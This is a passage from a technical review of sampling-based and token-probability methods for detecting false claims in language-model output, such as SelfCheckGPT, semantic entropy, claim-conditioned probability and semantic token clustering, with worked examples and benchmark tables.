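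The simplest variant doesn't use meaning. It counts how often each word of the sentence occurs in the main answer and the samples, and scores the sentence by its rarest word. If "Uppsala" hardly appears in the other biographies, the sentence gets a high score.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, nearly all about people and averaging about 185 tokens. Annotators marked 40% of the 1,908 sentences as entirely false, 33% as partly false and 27% as correct. Each variant compared the sentences with 20 samples.

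The first three columns of results below show the area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100, for finding three kinds of sentence. "Isolated inventions" are entirely false sentences in articles that are not false throughout. The last column shows the correlation between an article's average score and its average human rating.

| Score | Any error | Isolated inventions | Correct sentences | Correlation for whole articles |
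|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, LLM prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The NLI variant beat GPT-3's token probabilities on every measure, even though it used only text. However, it scored only 45.2 on isolated invented claims, which are closer to what a reader of a mostly correct answer needs to find.

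In the same experiment, Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's actual Wikipedia article. On the easy test, finding any error, this made almost no difference (the NLI model scored 91.2 instead of 92.5), so agreement among samples was a good substitute for a real reference. It was a weaker substitute on the hard test, finding isolated inventions, where using the Wikipedia paragraph raised the prompt variant's score from 53.2 to 65.3.

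These results come from a model that got most of its sentences wrong. More recently, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested the NLI variant on small models and short answers, treating each main answer as a single unit. With five samples on 200 trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.72 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 3B. A simple measure of word overlap between the answers did at least as well, with 0.84 and 0.87. The uncertainty is large because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval of the NLI variant runs from 0.54 to 0.88.

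### Samples that leave the fact out

A sample that omits a fact does not contradict it. A short biography cannot cover everything, so two biographies from the same model may include different details.

The NLI formula handles such samples badly. When the classifier gives "neutral" a high probability, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction are both close to zero, and their ratio depends on tiny differences between them. In the Berg example, the biography that leaves out her studies has an entailment probability of 0.02 and a contradiction probability of 0.03, and contributes a score of 0.60. If the two values were swapped, it would contribute 0.40, and the sentence's score would drop from 0.52 to 0.48. The prompt variant has a different fault. Its question is whether the sample supports the sentence, so the correct answer for a biography that omits her studies is "no", which counts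 as much against the sentence as a contradiction.

Zhang and colleagues proposed LUQ, which measures entailment instead of contradiction because a sample that does not contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. But LUQ's formula, like SelfCheckGPT's, leaves out the neutral label, so for any sentence and sample it gives exactly one minus the SelfCheckGPT score. LUQ still correlated better with factuality than SelfCheckGPT in most of their comparisons, probably because it checks every answer against all the others and averages the results, while SelfCheckGPT checks only the main answer.

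A formula can change how omissions count only if it keeps the neutral label. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three confidence scores, which are shown here with their values for the Berg example. A higher value means more confidence in the sentence.

| Confidence score, averaged over samples | Contribution of the sample that omits her studies | Average over all five samples |
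|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Entailment divided by entailment plus contradiction | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| One minus contradiction probability | 0.97 | 0.63 |

When a sample omits a claim, the plain entailment probability is low, but one minus the contradiction probability is almost as high as if the sample agreed. Bouchard and colleagues tested the three scores on single claims from five LLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 texts on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten samples for each prompt. Plain entailment had the highest AUROC for every model on both collections.

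So omissions do seem to help identify false claims, perhaps because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned well but rarely invents the same detail twice. The result may partly reflect the grading. An LLM judged each claim against the Wikipedia article on the subject, so a true but obscure claim missing from the article could count as an error, and samples are likely to omit such claims too. The advantage also disappeared on the science and geography texts when Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores into a score for each whole answer. In that setting, scores based on the absence of contradiction correlated best with factuality.

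Plain entailment is therefore a reasonable default for ranking claims, but a low average score does not show whether the other samples contradicted the claim or never mentioned it. Counting entailing, neutral and contradicting samples separately distinguishes these cases.

### From sentences to claims

Scoring whole sentences is also a problem when a sentence mixes true and false claims. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct, but only 46% of the sentences were.

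The remedy is to extract the claims with an LLM first and then compare each claim with every sample. Zhang and colleagues found that this version of LUQ consistently outperformed the one that compares sentences. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, the highest AUROC across all combinations of model and collection was 0.80 for claims and 0.72 for sentences.

Claim scores also make it possible to repair an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, claim accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. An LLM can then write a new answer from the remaining claims, but it is shorter and may lack correct facts that scored low.

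More elaborate comparisons added little. One method also extracts claims from all the samples, links each claim to every answer that entails it, and scores each claim by how central it is in the resulting network. Its AUROC differed from that of plain entailment by less than 0.01 in all ten combinations of model and collection.

### Writing a question for each claim

Farquhar and colleagues instead scored single claims by adapting semantic entropy. Their procedure turns each claim into questions, because a question fixes the topic. If the model simply rewrote each sentence of a biography several times, given the text before it, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The entropy of the versions would then reflect the model's uncertainty about which fact comes next rather than about the facts.

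1. An LLM lists the factual claims in the main answer.
2. For each claim, an LLM writes six questions that the claim might answer. It does so in two batches of three, because a single batch sometimes misses an obvious aspect of the claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the original request and the text that precedes the claim.
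4. A classifier groups the three answers and the claim itself by meaning, and the discrete formula gives the semantic entropy for that question.
5. The score of the claim is the average entropy over its six questions.

For the claim that Anna Berg studied medicine in Uppsala, one question might be where she studied. If two answers are Uppsala and one is Lund, the claim and the two Uppsala answers form one cluster and Lund forms another. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. Another question might be what she studied. If all three answers are medicine, the entropy is 0. With only these two questions, the claim would score 0.28, the mean of the two entropies.

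Strict two-way entailment would often separate a short answer such as "Uppsala" from the full claim, so Farquhar and colleagues counted two texts as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Because GPT-4 declined to answer some questions, they assigned the maximum entropy to any question for which more than half of the answers contained an expression such as "unknown" or "not available".

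Because the entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, it can be the same whether the claim is in the larger cluster or the smaller one. If all three answers are Lund, contradicting the claim, the clusters have sizes 3 and 1 and the entropy is 0.56. The entropy is also 0.56 when two answers support the claim and one does not. A contradiction score would be about 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

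Averaging over questions can also hide an error. Suppose only one of a claim's six questions targets its one false detail, and the three answers to that question differ from each other and from the claim. That question has the maximum entropy of 1.39, but the average is only 0.23 if all answers to the other five agree with the claim. A correct claim scores higher, at 0.28, if three of its six questions each produce one stray answer.

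Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than two alternatives: asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and a version of P(True) that also showed GPT-4 the new answers to the questions. But once more than 20% of the claims were rejected, the claims that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate than those that semantic entropy kept. Because the test included only 45 false claims, all from one model, it shows that the procedure can work but gives little idea of its accuracy elsewhere.

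Bouchard and colleagues later tested the question-based approach on a much larger scale. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models for the best version of each method.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, compared with the samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims, through questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences, compared with the samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
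| Sentences, through questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

The questions did much worse than a direct comparison on claims. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the claims. One example is the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a writer, presenter and singer, so different answers do not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer but reveals the claim. The full sentence, which lists all her professions, allows a better question.

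This does not refute the result of Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger claims that often combined several facts and wrote six questions per claim, whereas Bouchard and colleagues wrote one. Bouchard and colleagues also compared the new answers only with each other, not with the claim, so if a model answers "Lund" every time, a claim that names Uppsala still gets a high confidence score. The comparison does show that the approach depends heavily on the questions, and Farquhar and colleagues name question-writing as the main source of errors in their procedure. When whole samples are available, comparing claims with them directly is simpler and was more accurate on the larger test.

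### Using each sample's stance as its cluster

One can also compute an entropy for a claim without writing questions. An NLI model labels each sample as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral towards it, and the three labels serve as the clusters. Of the five biographies of Anna Berg, two entail the claim, two contradict it and one is neutral. These shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.05, close to the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10.

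This variant is cheap because it reuses the same samples for every claim, but the entropy measures only how evenly the labels are spread.

| Entail | Neutral | Contradict | Entropy of the labels | Share that entail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A claim gets an entropy of 0 whether every other sample supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and an invented detail may be one that no other sample mentions. Adding the main answer as one more entailing text helps a little, since five neutral samples then give an entropy of 0.45. But entropy still doesn't distinguish support from lack of support, because five entailing samples and one neutral one would give nearly the same value. The stance labels are more useful as plain counts, or as the share of samples that entail the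 claim.

The labels also group together answers that disagree with each other. Stockholm and Lund share a cluster because both contradict Uppsala, even though a model that names three cities is less certain than one that alternates between two.

### Errors before the comparison

All these methods assume that a sentence or claim keeps its meaning when taken out of the original answer. Pronouns can break this assumption. Suppose the biography reads "Her mother taught in Uppsala. She studied medicine there." SelfCheckGPT compares the second sentence, unaltered, with the samples. A classifier given "She studied medicine there" and a sample about Anna Berg will probably take "she" to be Anna, and may count the sample as support for a statement about her mother. "There" also no longer refers to Uppsala, so a sample that places the studies in Lund may not register as a contradiction.

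Claim extraction can solve this by replacing pronouns with names, but an LLM has to decide whom each pronoun refers to. If it writes "Anna Berg studied medicine in Uppsala" when the sentence was about her mother, the samples may contradict the claim and the detector will flag a correct sentence. Extraction can also drop a qualification. "According to one account, she studied in Lund" may become "She studied in Lund", which is a stronger statement. If the LLM fails to extract a claim, that claim is never scored and any error in it goes unnoticed. Later steps cannot correct these mistakes because they use only the extracted claims.

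How often this happens depends on the text and the extracting model. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's list of claims for all their biographies, but the biographies were short and factual. Bouchard and colleagues excluded subjective claims from their evaluation because nobody could mark them as true or false. A detector in ordinary use would have to filter out such claims itself or give them scores that mean little.

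Even when claims are extracted perfectly, an error in the preceding text can make a later error harder to detect. In the question-based procedure, the model answers the questions with the preceding part of the main answer in its context. If that part wrongly places Anna Berg's childhood in Lund, the model may consistently answer that she also studied there, and the low entropy will make this second error look correct. Chakrabarti (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. In long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, he computed the semantic entropy of claims that a web check had failed to support. Claims that directly followed another unsupported claim had 28 to 34% lower entropy than the first in a run, and there were almost four times as many of them. He compared only unsupported claims, so the result does not show how much worse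 the score separates true claims from false ones. It does suggest that a low score is less reliable when the detector has already flagged the preceding claim.

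## Claim-conditioned probability: comparing the alternative tokens at one position

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) needs only the main answer and the probabilities of the most likely alternative words at each position, whereas the methods in the two preceding sections need further answers from the model. Fadeeva and colleagues developed CCP to mark doubtful claims inside a long text. They avoided sampling because it requires generating many answers, and because samples of a long text can differ so much that a claim in one has no counterpart in another.

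### Why a model's probability may be split

Suppose a model is writing the biography of an actress and has reached the words "She began her career in". The next word might be "film", "cinema", "theatre" or "1998", and the model gives some probability to each. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that such a split can reflect:

- Claim type uncertainty concerns which claim to make next. The sentence could name a field ("film") or a year ("1998"). A biography that leaves out the year, or gives it later, is no less factual.
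- Surface form uncertainty concerns how to word a claim. "Film" and "cinema" make the same claim here.
- Claim uncertainty concerns what the claim says. "Film" and "theatre" are rival accounts of where she started, so if both have a high probability, the model may not know which is right.

Only claim uncertainty concerns whether the claim is true, but all three kinds of uncertainty lower the probability of the word the model writes. A score based on that probability alone therefore flags many correct claims.

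Semantic entropy removes uncertainty about wording, but not uncertainty about which claim comes next. The latter hardly matters when the answer is a single fact, but it matters in a biography, where almost every sentence could be about several different topics.

### Deriving the ratio

CCP is the probability of what the written word means, given that the model is making this type of claim. If x_j is the word at position j and x_{<j} is the text before it, the definition is

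$$CCP(x_j) = P(\text{Meaning}(x_{1:j}) \mid x_{<j}, \text{ClaimType}(x_{1:j}))$$

This conditional probability equals the probability of the meaning and the claim type together, divided by the probability of the claim type. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type, so the numerator equals the probability of the meaning alone.

Both probabilities are sums over words. Let M be the set of words v that would give the text the same meaning as x_j, and R the set of words that would make the same type of claim, whether or not they agree with x_j. Then

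$$CCP(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{v \in M} P(v \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{v \in R} P(v \mid x_{<j})}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all words that mean the same thing, to account for differences in wording. The denominator leaves out every word that would have started a different kind of claim, so uncertainty about which topic comes next isn't counted.

An NLI model decides which words belong to which set. It compares the text ending in an alternative word with the text ending in the written word. If the label is entailment, the alternative has the same meaning and the same claim type, so it enters both sums. If the label is contradiction, it makes the same type of claim but says something else, so it enters only the denominator. A neutral label counts as a sign of a different claim type, and the alternative drops out. For K candidates v_1 to v_K, the ratio for a word becomes

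$$CCP_{word}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\, \text{label}_k = e} P(v_k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\, \text{label}_k \in \{e, c\}} P(v_k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where e stands for entailment and c for contradiction. A claim C usually contains several words, and its uncertainty is one minus the product of their ratios:

$$CCP_{claim}(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} CCP_{word}(x_j)$$

A high score means confidence for a word but uncertainty for a claim. Because no ratio exceeds 1, adding a word to a claim can raise its uncertainty but never lower it.

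### The procedure step by step

1. Split the answer into claims with an LLM, and have it list the words of the original sentence on which each claim rests.
2. For each of these words, take the K most probable candidates at its position, including the word that the model wrote. The standard setting is K = 10.
3. Complete the candidates to whole words, since many tokens are only fragments. Beam search with K beams does this.
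4. Put each alternative in place of the written word, keeping only the words of the claim that come before it.
5. Run the NLI model with the text containing the alternative as the premise and the text containing the written word as the hypothesis.
6. Drop the neutral alternatives and compute the ratio for the word.
7. Set the ratio to 1 for function words such as "the", "in" and "her", which come from a standard list.
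8. Multiply the ratios over the claim and subtract the product from 1.

A program can then highlight every claim whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold chosen on separate validation data. If a word belongs to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one, Fadeeva and colleagues leave it unmarked.

Suppose the model writes "She began her career in film" in the actress's biography. The candidates for the last word are as follows.

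| Candidate | Probability | Label against "film" | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.40 | The written word | Both sums |
| cinema | 0.15 | Entailment | Both sums |
| theatre | 0.20 | Contradiction | Denominator only |
| radio | 0.10 | Contradiction | Denominator only |
| 1998 | 0.10 | Neutral | Neither sum |

The numerator is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 and the denominator is 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.85, so the ratio is 0.65. "She", "her" and "in" are function words and count as 1. If "began" has a ratio of 0.95 and "career" a ratio of 0.90, the product is 0.55 and the uncertainty of the claim is 0.45. Using the raw probability of "film" instead of its ratio would give an uncertainty of 0.66. The difference comes entirely from the probabilities of "cinema" and "1998", neither of which contradicts the claim.

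Entailment only has to hold from the alternative to the written word, so a more specific alternative counts as agreement, but a more general one usually does not. If the model writes that someone studied art, the alternative "painting" supports the claim, because a person who studied painting studied art. If the model writes "painting", the alternative "art" is probably neutral, and the method excludes it.

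Agnimo and colleagues found that the version of CCP in LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores, departs from these steps. It compares the bare tokens in both directions, without placing them in a sentence, so its results do not test the full procedure.

### The biography experiments

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on models that are now several generations old. They had GPT-4 list 100 of the most famous people since 1900, then had four models write an English biography of each person in at most 256 tokens. The biographies contained between 1,407 and 3,875 claims per model. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, labeled the claims by retrieving Wikipedia passages and having ChatGPT judge whether they supported each claim.

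CCP had the highest AUROC for every model. In the table below, claim probability is the product of the raw probabilities of the claim's words, and token entropy is the highest entropy at any position in the claim. For P(True), the model judges whether its own claim is true.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Claim probability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
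| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

An AUROC of 0.66 is a clear improvement on 0.60, but a method with that score still ranks a false claim below a true one about a third of the time. The practical gain over guessing can be small, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. FactScore found no support for about 22% of Vicuna's claims, so guessing would score about 0.22, and CCP scored 0.24. On Mistral 7B, guessing would score about 0.29 and CCP scored 0.34. The gain was much larger on Jais 13B, where guessing would score about 0.16 and CCP scored 0.33.

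Scores were lowest on GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that this limit hurt CCP's performance. It probably explains only a small part of the gap, because reducing K from ten to five on Vicuna 13B lowered the AUROC by just 0.02, and the scores that do not use alternatives were also close to chance on GPT-3.5.

Two annotators also checked 100 of Vicuna's claims against Wikipedia, and a claim counted as supported only if both judged it so. On these labels, CCP reached 0.78, against 0.69 for token entropy, the best of the simple scores. FactScore reached only 0.72, even though it uses an outside source and CCP does not. This is encouraging for CCP, but the sample contained only about 30 false claims, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, which is larger than the gap between CCP and FactScore.

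CCP correctly gave a high uncertainty, 0.82, to one biography's claim that Marie Stopes died on 20 October 1958 (she died on 2 October). But it gave only 0.14 to the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which the annotators judged false, and 1.0 to the true claim that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute.

CCP also scored highest in three other languages, all with human labels. It scored 0.68 on Russian biographies by Vikhr 7B and 0.66 on Arabic ones by Jais 13B, where the next best scores were 0.63 and 0.61. On Chinese biographies by Yi 6B, it scored 0.64, just ahead of P(True) at 0.63. On Arabic biographies by GPT-4, all the scores were close to guessing, perhaps because only 7.5% of the claims were false.

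All the scores became less reliable as the English biographies went on. Fadeeva and colleagues think that models start with well-known facts and then move to more obscure ones. In Vicuna's biographies, the share of supported claims fell as the text went on, so the scores were least reliable where errors were most common.

### Which parts of the method matter

Fadeeva and colleagues changed one part of CCP at a time and measured the effect on Vicuna's English biographies.

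| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.66 |
| Five alternatives instead of ten | 0.64 |
| NLI model sees only the two words | 0.64 |
| NLI model sees everything before the word in its sentence | 0.59 |
| Function words treated like other words | 0.63 |
| Lowest ratio in the claim instead of the product | 0.64 |
| Average ratio in the claim instead of the product | 0.65 |
| NLI model with 22 million parameters instead of 350 million | 0.66 |

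Most of these differences are small compared with the stated uncertainty of 0.03 or more. The exception is the longer context. When the NLI model's input includes the whole sentence up to the word, the two texts are almost identical, and the model tends to label them as entailment even if the last words conflict. Contradictions then drop out of the denominator, and the ratios move towards 1. The words of the claim alone give enough context to interpret the alternative without obscuring it.

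*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of short factual answers in four European languages, offers a partial check. It adapted CCP to newer small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, where CCP reached an AUROC of 0.77. Its claims are sentence fragments, cut at punctuation and function words, so it gave the NLI model a window of tokens on both sides of the word.

| Tokens on each side | AUROC with 10 alternatives | AUROC with 24 alternatives |
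|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| 8 | 0.772 | 0.775 |

Using more than ten alternatives barely improved the results, which agrees with the biography experiments, where the AUROC levelled off at eight alternatives. A wider context did no harm here, although answers averaged under 25 tokens, so eight tokens on each side covered much of an answer. The results for context may differ because the window in *MUCH* also includes the words that follow, making the fragment closer to a complete sentence. But those words come from the original answer and may not fit the alternative.

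A more serious disagreement is over how large the NLI model must be. The 2024 ablation suggests that 22 million parameters are enough, which would let CCP run with much less compute. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) tested NLI models with 70, 100 and 350 million parameters and concluded that CCP's accuracy depends on a strong one. The earlier test used one language and one model, and its margins of about 0.06 could have hidden a moderate loss. The later test covered four languages and 16 models, so its result deserves more weight for text other than English biographies.

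In *MUCH*, Dentan and colleagues used an NLI model trained on English and found that CCP performed poorly in the other languages, especially Spanish. A CCP score for a Spanish answer therefore depends on both the LLM's knowledge of the subject and how well an English classifier handles Spanish.

### Replacing the NLI model with clusters of tokens

CCP runs the NLI model for nearly every alternative at every content word. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) avoids these runs by determining in advance which tokens mean the same.

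Semantic Token Clustering (STC) uses the LLM's own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the network. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm divides the whole vocabulary into 16,000 groups. For Llama 3 8B, one group contains "TV", "television" and their capitalised forms, and another contains "plane", "airplane" and "aircraft". Clustering takes at most about half an hour on the models tested and is needed only once per model.

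Clusters alone do not handle tokens that are only parts of words. If the model writes "television" as the two tokens "tele" and "vision", it may also have given probability to the single token "television", which would have produced the same text. STC therefore adds prefix matching, which counts a candidate as agreeing if the rest of the answer begins with it, ignoring capitals and spaces.

Let y_i be the token at position i, x the question, and T_i the set of tokens that share a cluster with y_i or match the rest of the answer as a prefix. STC adds up their probabilities and multiplies the sums over the n tokens of the answer:

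$$\hat{p}_c(y_i) = \sum_{t \in T_i} p(t \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad S(x, y) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat{p}_c(y_i)$$

As in CCP, function words do not count. Numerals stay out of the clusters, because two numbers can have similar embeddings without being equal.

STC's formula has no counterpart to CCP's denominator. If "film" and "cinema" share a cluster, STC gives the word in the earlier example 0.55, while CCP gives it 0.65, because STC still counts the probability on "1998" as doubt. STC corrects for wording but not for the choice of the next claim. Cao and colleagues tested it only on short answers to questions that ask for one fact, where the question largely determines what type of claim to make, so their results do not show that it would work as well on biographies.

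The test ran six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 15,602 questions from three collections. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STC | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| STC without prefix matching | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
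| STC without clusters | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| CCP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy with five extra samples | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

STC scored higher than CCP in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, usually by 0.01 or less, and reduced the added running time by 98% on average. So a table of related tokens can replace the NLI model on short answers without losing accuracy.

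The ablation also shows that correcting for wording helps modestly, with the full method scoring 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the plain probability of the answer. On Natural Questions, most of that gain came from the clusters, while on TriviaQA, clusters and prefix matching were about equally useful. The two overlap because variants such as "Television" and "television" share a cluster and also match as prefixes.

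With one exception, the clustering settings hardly affected the AUROC. Using 8,000 groups instead of 16,000 changed it by about 0.001. The exception was a rule that merges two groups whenever their closest members are similar. This rule can chain together words that have little in common, and it lowered the AUROC for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions from 0.78 to 0.65.

STC's main weakness is that it handles words with several meanings poorly, because each token has one embedding and belongs to one cluster in every context. "Plane" shares a cluster with "aircraft", which is wrong in an answer about geometry. Cao and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the model gives very little probability to words that do not fit the context, so adding the probability of "aircraft" changes almost nothing. Their argument does not cover words that the clustering wrongly separates. If "coach"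 is in the cluster with "bus", it will count as different from "trainer" in an answer about football, where both fit.

Prefix matching has a similar weakness. The token "t" is a prefix of "television", but it could also have started "theatre". STC counts all of the token's probability as agreement with "television", whereas CCP first completes the fragment to a word and then compares meanings.

### Finding contradictions from neighbouring words

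STC looks for alternatives that agree with the written token, while Dentan and colleagues, in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, look for ones that conflict with it, also without an NLI model. They reason that conflicting tokens can replace one another in a sentence. For example, a model that is unsure of a price might give high probabilities to both "699" and "499" after "$1,", and these numbers appear next to mostly the same tokens in ordinary text.

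The method counts which tokens most often stand directly before or after each token in Wikipedia. If N_i and N_j are the sets of the most frequent neighbours of tokens i and j, the non-contradiction score is

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{\min(|N_i|, |N_j|)}$$

except that it is always 1 if one token is a prefix of the other. With four neighbours each, three of them in common, the score is 0.25, which indicates a likely contradiction. The method then combines these scores with the token probabilities into a single entropy for the position. This entropy is high only if the probability is spread over several tokens and those tokens contradict one another.

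Synonyms are a difficulty because words like "film" and "cinema" can also replace each other. Dentan and colleagues compared 100 pairs of synonyms with 100 pairs of related but different words, and the synonyms got substantially higher non-contradiction scores. The heuristic therefore distinguishes the two kinds of pair on average, though it can still fail on a single pair.

On 698 human-annotated answers, CCP kept the highest AUROC, but the new score did better among the claims that each method ranked as most doubtful. Up to the point where each method had found a fifth of all false claims, an average of 78% of the claims flagged by the new score were false, against 69% for CCP. This range matters most if a program should interrupt the reader only for claims that are fairly likely to be false. However, the comparison uses the settings that worked best for each method on these same answers,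 which can inflate all the results. Dentan and colleagues report that the chosen settings also worked well on 4,673 further answers, which were labeled by LLMs.

### Assumptions that can fail

CCP treats a neutral label as a sign that an alternative belongs to a different type of claim. But an alternative can also be neutral because both versions could be true. A person can win both an Emmy and a Golden Globe, so "She won an Emmy" does not contradict "She won a Golden Globe". If the model splits its probability between the two awards, the NLI model may label the alternative neutral, and the ratio would then omit the uncertainty about which award she won. The same could happen in the example of the actress. If the classifier labels "theatre" and "radio" neutral because someone can start out in film, theatre and radio at once, CCP excludes them and the ratio rises from 0.65 to 1, although the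 model's probabilities have not changed.

Even a word with a probability of 0.05 gets a ratio of 1 if all its alternatives are neutral. CCP is therefore better suited to facts that can have only one correct value, such as a date of birth, than to lists of awards, films or professions.

The derivation also requires each meaning to belong to one type of claim, but some words belong to two. After "She began her career in", the word "Hollywood" names a place and suggests a field, so no single label captures its relation to "film".

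The NLI model's task is harder here than in training because its input stops at the word in question. In the sentence "She won three awards as a director", the comparison at "three" might be between "She won three" and "She won two", neither of which is a complete statement or specifies what is being counted. The model was trained mainly on whole sentences, and Fadeeva and colleagues say its performance on other kinds of text needs more study.

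Skipping function words improved the AUROC, but some function words carry facts. The standard English list includes "not", "before" and "after", so if a model is uncertain whether someone left a company before or after a merger, CCP omits the uncertainty at that word. Grammar can also shift uncertainty onto a skipped word. If a model gives similar probabilities to "an actress" and "a writer", part of the uncertainty is in the choice between "an" and "a". Once the model has written "an", it may give "actress" a high probability, and CCP scores only "actress".

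Limiting the comparison to K alternatives has a milder effect. When the model writes its most probable word, the ratio cannot fall below 1/K, because none of the other candidates has a higher probability. The minimum is therefore 0.1 with ten alternatives and 0.2 with five. As a result, a surname chosen from ten plausible candidates can get the same ratio as one chosen from a hundred. Both surnames still look doubtful, but the score cannot show which is more doubtful.

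A more basic limit is that CCP never generates the text that would follow an alternative. Suppose the model writes "She won the prize in 1998", and the main alternative to "won" was "was". The text "She was" is neutral towards "She won", so CCP leaves it out of the calculation. But it might have continued as "She was awarded the prize", which makes the same claim, or as "She was nominated for the prize but lost", which contradicts it. Sampling would distinguish these cases, which CCP treats alike, because every sample is a finished text. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that whole noun or verb phrases might be a better unit than single words, though comparing them would require generating more text for each alternative.

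Like the question-based procedure, CCP takes the preceding text as given, so an earlier error can hide a later one. Once a biography has wrongly credited the actress with a film, the model may assign a probability near 1 to naming that film's real director as her colleague.

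## How well these scores find false answers

Most of the accuracy figures in the preceding sections come from the researchers who developed the methods and chose the questions, models and labels. Independent tests, which run many scores on the same answers, give lower and less consistent results for both families of methods.

### A comparison of 46 scores

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores, including semantic entropy and CCP, on answers from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. They drew ten samples per prompt at temperature 1 and used the same DeBERTa classifier for every score that needs an NLI model. They tested the scores on nearly 2,000 answers per model for each of four tasks, each with its own definition of an error.

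| Task | What the model does | What counts as an error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summarises supplied material, answers questions about it or turns data into text | Human annotators found at least one passage that the material contradicts or does not support | 57–67% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Answers short factual questions from memory | An LLM judged the answer wrong | 86–93% |
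| LongWiki | Writes long answers from memory | A combined measure of the accuracy and number of claims is below 0.5 | 74–89% |
| NonExistentRefusal | Answers questions about invented things | The model fails to reject the false premise | 83–96% |

The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. The probability of the answer is the plain product of its token probabilities, and the number of meanings is the count of semantic clusters. AlignScore is a trained model that checks the answer against a reference text, so its AUROC roughly indicates how much an outside source adds.

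| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Number of meanings | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

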